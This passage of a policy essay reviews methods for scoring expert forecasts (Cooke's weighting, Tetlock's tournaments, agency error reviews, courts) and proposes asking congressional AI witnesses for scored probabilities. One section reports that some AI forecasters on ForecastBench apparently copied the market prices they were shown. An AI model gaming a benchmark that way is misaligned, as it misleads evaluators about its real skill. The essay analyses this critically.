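The table applies the method to three experts who each answered ten questions. The experts and the figures are invented. Experts who give narrower ranges get higher information scores.

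| Expert | Answers in the four bands | Mismatch | Accuracy score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 82% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 18% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |

For expert A, the mismatch is:

20 × [0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05)] ≈ 1.5

Each expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score times their information score, but anyone whose accuracy score is below a cut-off, here 0.05, gets no weight. Expert C sounded the most precise, but the correct answers to six of the ten questions fell outside C's ranges. Suppose the experts' answers to the study's main question imply chances of 10%, 30% and 60% that a valve will fail within ten years. The simple average is 33%, while the weighted average is 14%.

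Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight. According to Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel its best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The others stay in the study, and their reasoning is still recorded.

### Does weighting experts work?

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, although the organisers had checked their credentials before choosing them.

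The researchers tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by shuffling the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies, so some experts seem to be consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

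The researchers also tested whether the weights helped on new questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions, compared the weighted panel with a simple average on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. On a measure that combined accuracy and information, the weighted panel did better in 42 of the 49 studies. If weighting made no difference, the chance of a result this good would be about one in five million.

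Most of the gain came from narrower ranges. On the new questions, the weighted panels had an average accuracy score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the simple averages. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The benefit is also smaller for someone who only wants a best guess. Averaging the experts' middle figures produced typical errors 65% larger than those from a weighted average of their full ranges, and 46% larger than those from a simple average of those ranges. Most of this improvement came from using the full ranges, and weighting the experts cut the typical error by only about 12%.

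Cooke helped carry out much of this research, so its critics deserve attention. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that weighting experts unequally was unlikely to bring significant benefits, because expertise is hard to measure validly. Cooke (2015) replied that they had ignored a large body of public data on experts' performance.

Other critics did use the data. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, weighted the experts by their answers to the rest, and used those weights to predict the removed question. Weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Colson and Cooke object that this kind of test is biased, because removing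 a question gives more weight to the experts who got it wrong. Their objection is sound, but it also shows how much the weights can depend on a single question.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, which used 58 people's forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. The 13 questions included how much bleached coral the next survey of a reef would find. The researchers concluded that weighting people by their performance could improve the group's judgement, but that nobody could guarantee this in advance. Some participants had done better than their group's average, but nobody could have identified them from their credentials.

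An expert's score depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nane and Cooke looked at where the truth fell in the ranges that 20 experts gave for 16 questions about ice sheets. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation and differences between experts about 2%, so the same questions tended to surprise everyone. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that questions with a shared cause can give good experts bad scores. In simulations, the usual test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions seemed to contain only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. Cooke acknowledges that even ten unrelated questions can reveal only large differences between experts.

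Cooke's method and the Brier score can also rank experts differently. Nane and Cooke imagine two experts who each forecast the chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second gives rain a chance above 50% on 500 days, and it rains on 495 of those days and on five of the other 500. The second expert is badly calibrated, because it rains on only 1% of the days with a 45% forecast, but gets the better Brier score. Nane and Cooke treat this as a flaw in the Brier score, but someone deciding only whether to carry an umbrella should prefer the second expert, who is on the right side of 50% on 99% of days, compared with 75% for the first.

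Weighting may help most when some panel members are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's approach to combine answers from AI models. Simple averages were competitive when all the models were strong, and weighting had a clearer advantage when the pool included unreliable ones.

### Tetlock and the intelligence tournaments

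From the 1980s to 2003, Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. They predicted, for example, whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the typical expert did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended past trends.

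Tetlock found that experts who drew on many ideas, whom he called "foxes", were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big theory. Experts who were more in demand with the media tended to be less accurate, so a committee that invites witnesses because they are well known may get worse forecasts. When their forecasts failed, many experts said they had been almost right, or right but too early. The scores had no effect on their careers because Tetlock kept their names secret.

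The US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' probabilities in 1976 but dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them, according to Cooke and colleagues. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a four-year tournament to find better forecasting methods. Research teams recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast events such as elections and military clashes by fixed dates. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the tournament.

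The Good Judgment Project called its most accurate 2% of forecasters superforecasters. Sam Winter-Levy and Jacob Trefethen report in Good Authority that superforecasters increased their lead over other forecasters the following year. If they had only been lucky, their results would have fallen back towards the average. *An IRT forecasting model linking proper scoring rules to item response theory* likewise found that skill estimates from the first three years predicted people's accuracy in the fourth. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) concludes that small groups of selected forecasters did better whether they traded in a prediction market or stated their probabilities directly.

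The best-known claim about superforecasters, that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information, is much weaker. Winter-Levy and Trefethen repeated it in 2015, when Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* came out. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (IFP, 2023), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, traces it to an unsourced leak to the Washington Post. An unpublished study did find a 35% difference, but it gave more weight to forecasts from amateurs who had been accurate in the past and did not do the same for the analysts. With comparable methods, the advantage shrank to 10% and was not statistically significant.

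Yagudin helps lead a forecasting group, so he had no obvious interest in playing down the claim. He and his co-author still suspect that the best forecasters outperform experts untrained in probability by 10% or more. They also found too few good comparisons to say whether top forecasters beat top experts, which a committee choosing between the two would need to know.

Access to secret information sometimes helps forecasters a lot. In early December 2021, American intelligence agencies warned of a "notable" risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, and they later called the risk "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022. This is only one event, though, and a Metaculus user gave one of the earliest warnings about COVID-19.

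Knowledge and forecasting skill seem to work best together. Leech and Yagudin cite a project in which experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert on 217 questions about infectious diseases. Experts who also had forecasting experience did best. But all the experts had volunteered to forecast, so they may have been unusually good at it.

Officials often want an explanation that a forecast doesn't contain. The superforecaster Michael Story recalled that Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, found explanations of how the pandemic would spread more useful than probabilities. A minister who knows only that cases will probably double can't tell which measure would prevent that.

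Well-known commentators have little reason to take part in tournaments because, as Winter-Levy and Trefethen point out, they are already at the top and a public score can only embarrass them. Tournament results are therefore better evidence about willing amateurs than about the people legislators usually hear.

### Official forecasts and a climate witness

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the budget, publishes the errors in its own projections. CBO (2026) reports that its June 2024 projection of federal revenue for fiscal year 2025, as later updated, was 6% too low, which equals the average size of its past errors. Without customs duties, which rose when the president raised tariffs, the error was 4%. CBO's spending projection was 2% too low, compared with an average error of 3%.

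Changes in the law make the forecasts harder to grade. CBO's forecasts assume that current laws will generally stay the same (CBO 2025, presentation), so a new tax cut can make one wrong even if the economists understood the economy perfectly. In its *Economic Forecasting Record* (CBO 2025), the agency compares its economic forecasts, some from as early as 1976, with those of the president's administration and two sets of private forecasts. If all these forecasters missed the same recession, CBO's error is poor evidence that Congress should have listened to someone else.

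The Energy Information Administration publishes similar reviews of its long-term projections. Large errors are easy to find in them, such as the mid-2000s projections that missed the shale gas boom. A legislator can use these reviews to judge how far to trust an agency's numbers, but not to find out which of its analysts were right.

Scientists have also re-examined the testimony that James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, gave to a Senate committee in June 1988. Hansen said he was 99% confident that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. He presented a model's temperature projections for three scenarios, in which greenhouse gases increased rapidly, increased more slowly, or leveled off after sharp cuts. He considered the middle scenario the most plausible.

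Ten years later the climatologist Patrick Michaels told a House committee that the forecast had failed, but he compared actual temperatures only with the first scenario. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2019). They found that the middle scenario had overestimated warming by about half, mostly because methane and some industrial gases increased less than Hansen had assumed. When they accounted for the actual amounts of gas, his model's results were consistent with the observed warming.

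Hansen's temperature forecast was therefore too high, but he was roughly right about how the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Researchers could judge the two separately only because he had published his assumptions. Amodei gave no comparable figures for the safeguards on which his biological forecast depended.

### Vetting experts without a score

American judges have to decide whether a jury may hear an expert at all. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable. It suggested several things to consider:

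- whether anyone can test the expert's theory or technique, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people use it;
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

A judge can exclude testimony based on an unreliable method, a harsher consequence than weather forecasters face. But a method's error rate doesn't measure the individual expert's accuracy, so a careless expert can benefit from a reliable technique. Many methods also have no known error rate. There was no good estimate for fingerprint comparison until 2011, when Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners pairs of prints from known sources. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the comparisons where the prints came from different people. Like Cooke, the researchers used questions whose answers only the organisers knew.

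Judges may also struggle to apply the test. In a survey of 400 state judges that Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published in 2001, only about 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates.

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the "science court". Scientists on each side of a dispute would present their evidence and question each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the outcome. The panel would publish its findings on the facts and leave policy decisions to politicians. In 1976 a presidential advisory group recommended trying the court as an experiment, and the idea attracted support from both political parties.

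No government ever set up a permanent science court. Critics doubted that anyone could neatly separate facts from values, since a panel asked whether a power line is "safe" must first decide how much risk is acceptable. They also feared that the format would reward skilled debaters and give one panel's opinion too much authority. In the late 1970s, Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota proposed a science court to settle a dispute over the health effects of a high-voltage power line. Farmers who opposed the line also wanted to argue about whether it was needed, and the two sides never agreed on terms. The operations researchers who audited missile-defence testimony in 1971 had met similar resistance from the scientists they criticised.

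### What the successes share

The table compares the systems, including how long a scorer has to wait for an answer.

| Field | What someone scores | Who scores it | What follows from a bad score | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Forecasts by people, offices and computer models | The weather service | Private feedback | Hours to days |
| Cooke's method | Answers to calibration questions | The study's analyst | Less weight, or none | Little or none |
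| Political tournaments | Probabilities for shared questions | The organiser | A low ranking | Mostly weeks or months |
| Budget and energy | An agency's projections | The agency | A published explanation | A year to decades |
| Hansen's testimony | Projections from one model | Other scientists and an opponent | Public argument | Decades |
| US courts | The reliability of a method | A judge | Exclusion | None |

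Weather forecasting has the best conditions for scoring experts, with thousands of similar events and an answer within days. The forecasting tournaments came close by asking hundreds of short-term questions. Cooke's method avoids the wait by asking experts questions that already have answers. The results are useful only if experts who do well on those questions also do well on the ones that matter, which nobody can check directly for rare accidents.

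A neutral scorer seems to matter less when the rules leave little room for judgement. The weather service grades its own forecasts, but rain gauge readings are hard to dispute. Neutrality matters much more when the question is vague or the scorer can choose what to compare, as Michaels did when he picked one of Hansen's three scenarios.

The systems that work also have some way to get experts to take part. Weather forecasters do so as part of their job, Cooke's experts must answer the calibration questions to influence the result, and tournament players enjoy competing. The science court in Minnesota had no such way to get either side to take part.

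## What has been proposed for AI policy, and would it work?

Several people have proposed ways to track predictions about AI or to give officials better ones. A web search found no proposal to score congressional witnesses on their own forecasts, though a single search could easily miss one. A committee could do this with its existing powers. It is less certain that legislators would use the results, because officials in Britain and the United States have often ignored forecasts prepared for them.

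### Tracking what experts say in public

The most ambitious idea is "reliability tracking", one of five possible uses of AI in *Design Sketches* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. An AI system would collect a person's public statements and take a sample of dated claims. It would check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against later events, and promises against what the person did. Readers would see a rating for each type of claim in their web browser, and could look up the individual verdicts or change the method. Ratings by topic could show, for example, that someone is reliable about computer chips but overpromises about release dates.

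Grading by hand is slow, and AI Forecast Ledger had logged only 11 predictions by September 2026. Forethought estimates that AI could assess one person's record for a few cents to a few hundred dollars. Even at $500 per person, checking four witnesses at each of 20 hearings would cost $40,000.

Vague claims are harder to grade. Forethought's best guess is to average the verdicts on all the plausible interpretations. Amodei's biological forecast came true if it meant that a developer could no longer rule out serious help from its AI, and probably failed if it meant that AI could get a novice through all the practical work. A system that gave the first reading 70% of the weight would grade the forecast 0.7, and one that gave it 30% would grade it 0.3. The grade therefore depends on weights that fair graders could dispute. Averaging also favours vague speakers, because a vague claim usually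 has some reading that came true.

Forethought expects people to game the ratings by saying only boring things or by deleting old predictions, so it suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes predictions. It considers the social problems bigger than the technical ones. Readers might not care about the ratings, people with bad ratings would attack the system or build rival ones, and some might sue. Its main answer is to publish the method so that anyone can check how a rating was reached.

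In March 2026, a contributor to the forum LessWrong proposed a more modest version, a site that would track predictions by influential people in AI. It would combine their forecasts on platforms such as Metaculus with predictions from interviews, posts and podcasts. Readers would submit the predictions from these other sources, and moderators would check them. The site would include people who had never agreed to take part, such as researchers at AI companies. If a prediction was too vague to score, the site could give a rough verdict, marked as uncertain, on whether the person seemed to have been right. The contributor had tried to build the site with an AI programming tool and found it too much work for one sitting.

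Neither design is specifically about testimony, but hearings would suit both of them. Transcripts are public and dated, and witnesses can't delete them.

### Crowd forecasts for officials

The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo written for the administration that took office in 2025, recommends supplying officials with new forecasts instead of grading old ones. It proposes that the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies return to crowd forecasting, which combines many people's probability estimates into one.

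The earlier intelligence tournaments mostly used questions that were easy to write and settle, which made them less relevant to policy. In the new programme, the officials who use the forecasts would help write the questions. A federally funded research centre, such as one at MITRE or RAND, would run it. Agencies would contribute their own estimates, which would quickly show where they disagreed. The results would go into regular briefings alongside traditional analysis, and someone would later review whether they had affected any decisions.

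The federation admits that earlier attempts to get probabilities into intelligence analysis had "fallen flat due in large part to internal politics". *Why forecasting fails decision makers* gives a fuller explanation. The essay is by a former British Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting. The adviser says that forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions officials never asked, and that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. Several people who had built AI forecasting tools told the adviser that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

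A forecast may also never reach the person it is for. The adviser worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and says a minister's private office will probably send back a submission as too technical if it contains a raw percentage. The British government has closed its internal forecasting market, and the American intelligence agencies have closed theirs.

The adviser's organisation runs forecasting workshops, and the adviser complains in the essay that funders prefer platforms and research. This is a reason for some caution, but the Federation of American Scientists, which wants a new platform, reports a similar failure. The adviser also thinks that forecasters care too much about small gains in accuracy, and that probabilities are most useful when they reveal a disagreement hidden by vague words such as "likely", as when two people in the same meeting discover that their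 estimates are 40 percentage points apart.

In Congress, a percentage in a staff memo could disappear in the same way as one in a minister's papers, but members hear directly any percentage that a witness states at a public hearing.

### What comes closest for witnesses

*Evidence Use in Congress* (Davis, Shaw and colleagues, 2018), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center think tank, listed 19 options. One was an "evidence record" for hearings. Congressional staff had reported trouble finding the studies that witnesses from executive agencies cited, so these witnesses would have to submit the studies or make sure the public could get them. The Library of Congress could preserve the records.

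The evidence record would cover only officials, so it would not have applied to Hammond, Turner Lee or Amodei. It would also show the sources of a claim, not what happened afterwards. But Davis and colleagues suggest keeping the record open for up to a year after the hearing so that agencies could add new evidence. A committee could use the same period to add the outcomes of short-term forecasts.

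The *CBO Oversight Act*, a U.S. House bill by Representative Ralph Norman, would require one forecaster, the director of the Congressional Budget Office, to testify at annual hearings of the two budget committees. Under an earlier version, the hearings could review the accuracy of the office's latest projections, according to the summary *HR-9714-118*. A House committee voted 21 to 12 to advance it. The office already publishes its errors. Members have a strong reason to question its estimates, which can make a bill look expensive, but an AI witness's forecast has no such official role.

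### An illustration: three questions for every witness

The following procedure is an illustration, not a published proposal.

1. Before a hearing, the chair and the senior minority member agree on three questions about the future. Each has a deadline, a source that will settle it, and a rule for what happens if the source stops publishing.
2. The letter of invitation asks every witness for a probability on each question and a few sentences of reasons.
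3. Witnesses send their answers with their written statements, before they see anyone else's.
4. The committee publishes the answers with the testimony.
5. After the deadline, a neutral body such as the Government Accountability Office looks up the outcomes, and the committee adds them to the record.

None of this needs a new rule, because chairs already write the invitations and House committees already publish written statements. The Government Accountability Office would have to agree to do the work, but it would have little to do if the questions were clear.

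The table shows how two invented witnesses might answer at a hearing in early 2027.

| Question, with a deadline of 31 December 2027 | Source that settles it | Witness A | Witness B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a public AI model complete software tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, at least half the time? | METR's published results | 80% | 40% |
| Will US unemployment have risen above 6% in any month of 2027? | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 20% | 5% |
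| Will OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta report that its agents broke into another organisation's systems during 2027? | The company's own statement | 70% | 60% |

Suppose the outcomes are yes, no and yes. Witness A's Brier score is 0.06 and witness B's is 0.17, but about nine-tenths of the gap comes from the first question. Detecting even a fairly large difference in skill can take 84 forecasts, which is 28 hearings at three forecasts per hearing, and few witnesses will testify that often.

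The answers would be more useful on the day of the hearing. A member could see that the witnesses were 40 points apart on the first question and ask each of them why.

The committee could also pool the forecasts of all its witnesses. Thirty hearings with four witnesses each would produce 360 forecasts if each witness made three. Forecasts on the same question aren't fully independent, but there might be enough of them to show whether AI witnesses as a group are much too confident.

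### Would witnesses answer, and would chairs ask?

A cautious witness could answer 50% to every question. Someone who believes 80% but says 50% should expect to worsen their Brier score by 0.09, but they wouldn't be scored for a year and might not care. Answering 50% throughout would at least look odd next to confident written testimony. A form with three blanks would also make it harder for witnesses to say they can't predict AI's future and then predict it anyway, as several did in June 2025.

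Some witnesses would have good reasons to refuse. A law professor may know nothing about METR's tests, and an executive's forecast about the company's own models might reveal confidential plans. The committee could let witnesses skip a question and print "declined" without treating it as a failure. But careful experts might decline more often than overconfident ones, or stop accepting invitations. Altman, a chief executive, has already declined to testify and faced few consequences.

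The objection that chairs may not want accuracy is harder to answer. A chair who has picked witnesses to support a bill gains little by publishing their uncertainty. However, other members could do part of the job themselves. After most hearings they can send witnesses written questions, and a minority member is free to send the same three questions to everyone on the panel. The member might have to publish the answers, since the committee might not print them, and a witness could ignore the questions.

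### Who would write the questions and grade the answers?

The 1971 audit of missile-defence testimony used a grader whom one of the accused scientists had once demoted. A fixed source reduces the risk of a biased grader, because looking up an unemployment rate takes no judgement. But a source can also have a stake in the result. METR's president testified at Hawley's hearing in September 2026, and a committee should not use METR's measurements to grade a forecast made by METR's own staff. The third question in the illustration relies on companies to report attacks by their own agents, so a correct forecast could look wrong if companies don't report them.

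A neutral grader doesn't help if the questions are biased. A chair who wanted to make AI look harmless could ask only about rare disasters in the coming year, which would almost certainly not happen. One solution is for each party to write one question and for both to agree on a third. Each party could then slant only one of the three questions on its own.

Another possibility is to grade experts' reasons as well as their numbers. In a reply to the Treasury adviser's essay, Oleksandr Bondar, who works on drug development, suggested that experts list the main reasons for a decision and mark the weak ones. They would seal the list until the outcome was known, then check whether the weak reasons were the ones that had mattered. This works for a single decision, so nobody has to wait for dozens of forecasts. But deciding which reason mattered takes far more judgement than looking up a number,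 which gives a biased grader more opportunity to skew the result.

### Could a good record mislead legislators?

An expert could build a good record with honest forecasts and then use it to make a false one more persuasive. For example, an executive might give honest, accurate probabilities about test scores for five years, then understate the danger of a product that a new bill would restrict. The LessWrong contributor raised this problem and thought it manageable as long as people didn't put most of their trust in a few highly rated forecasters. People in AI policy already do something like this, since the same few scientists appear on several panels. Keeping separate records for each subject would help a little, and so would looking more closely at an expert's interests when a forecast directly affects them.

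Scoring could also lead members to quote a witness's rating and ignore the reasons, and lead experts to copy whoever had the best rating. The experts' forecasts would then agree without adding any evidence, like the followers in Goldman's example. Asking experts for their answers before the hearing makes copying harder, and printing their reasons next to the numbers lets members question the reasoning.

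Making forecasts may improve the discussion. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. He suggests that good forecasting requires an open mind. Committee members could therefore answer the three questions too, perhaps in private. Most of the evidence comes from people who chose to forecast, so it may not apply to reluctant politicians.

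No version of this procedure can settle a disagreement about values, such as how much cost to impose on small companies to lower the risk of accidents. A witness with an excellent record of predictions has no special authority on that choice.

### Asking AI systems instead

A committee could also put its questions to an AI forecaster, usually a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT inside a program that leads it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Hiring human superforecasters for one problem can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

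The main evidence that AI forecasts are good enough comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Half of its questions come from public prediction sites and half from databases of things like share prices. The institute adjusts each forecaster's average Brier score for the difficulty of the questions, and converts it to an index:

100 × (1 − √Brier score)

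A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. In October 2026, Harford reported scores of about 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general models without special tuning. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event on a list, if all of them happened.

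In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the test scores of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable from those of superforecasters. The p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, so the differences could easily have been due to chance. This doesn't prove that the systems are as good as superforecasters, and the institute noted that its human forecasts dated from 2024.

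Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the announcement later that month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a lot to lose if AI can do the same job. It objected that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone, although they normally do better in teams, and had hardly updated their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* added that they had faced many questions under severe time pressure.

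Good Judgment also suspected AI systems of copying. On questions from prediction sites, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which serves as the crowd's probability. One older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a forecaster would do by submitting that price. The table gives index scores on these questions, mostly from August 2026.

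| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Most AI systems therefore made forecasts that were less accurate than the price they were given. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest. Both would pass a significance test without that correction, which Dominus argues is the fair standard for them because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters saw the price too, so copying the price can't easily explain why Cassi AI's system matched them.

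Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score had dropped by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts. The score fell because the questions used to calculate the index had changed. A committee that published witnesses' scores would have to keep them from shifting for the same reason.

Newer evidence supports the institute's broad conclusion. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be chance. But a team of all 274 AI systems was 12 points behind the professionals, so a committee's choice of system matters a great deal. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville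 (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in August that he had changed his mind and now thought AI was close to the best humans.

These tests mostly use questions about what will happen, not conditional questions about what would happen if Congress passed a bill. Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested this about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than the best humans at these questions.

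An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose an AI system correctly forecasts that serious AI accidents are more likely if Congress passes a licensing law. The reason might be that Congress would pass the law only after a series of accidents, not that the law would cause more. The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real law.

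AI forecasters also seem to be weak at predicting AI progress, the subject an AI committee cares about most. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Alexander, and AI has since solved one. Superforecasters also underestimated progress in AI forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Several systems matched it five months later. Many respondents had doubted that beating it would mean much, and one pointed out that with enough attempts, some system would do it by chance.

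Using AI forecasters also creates a conflict of interest, because many of them run on models from the companies that an AI law would regulate. Harford worries about powerful companies controlling such forecasts, because people often make predictions to shape the future. A committee could reduce the risk by collecting forecasts from systems built on several companies' models and publishing them all.

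The simplest way to use an AI forecaster would be to add its forecasts as another column in the table of witnesses' answers. The National Weather Service already compares its forecasters with its computer models in this way. If a witness's probability differed from the AI system's by 40 percentage points, the witness might well be right, especially about AI progress, but members would know to ask for the reasons.
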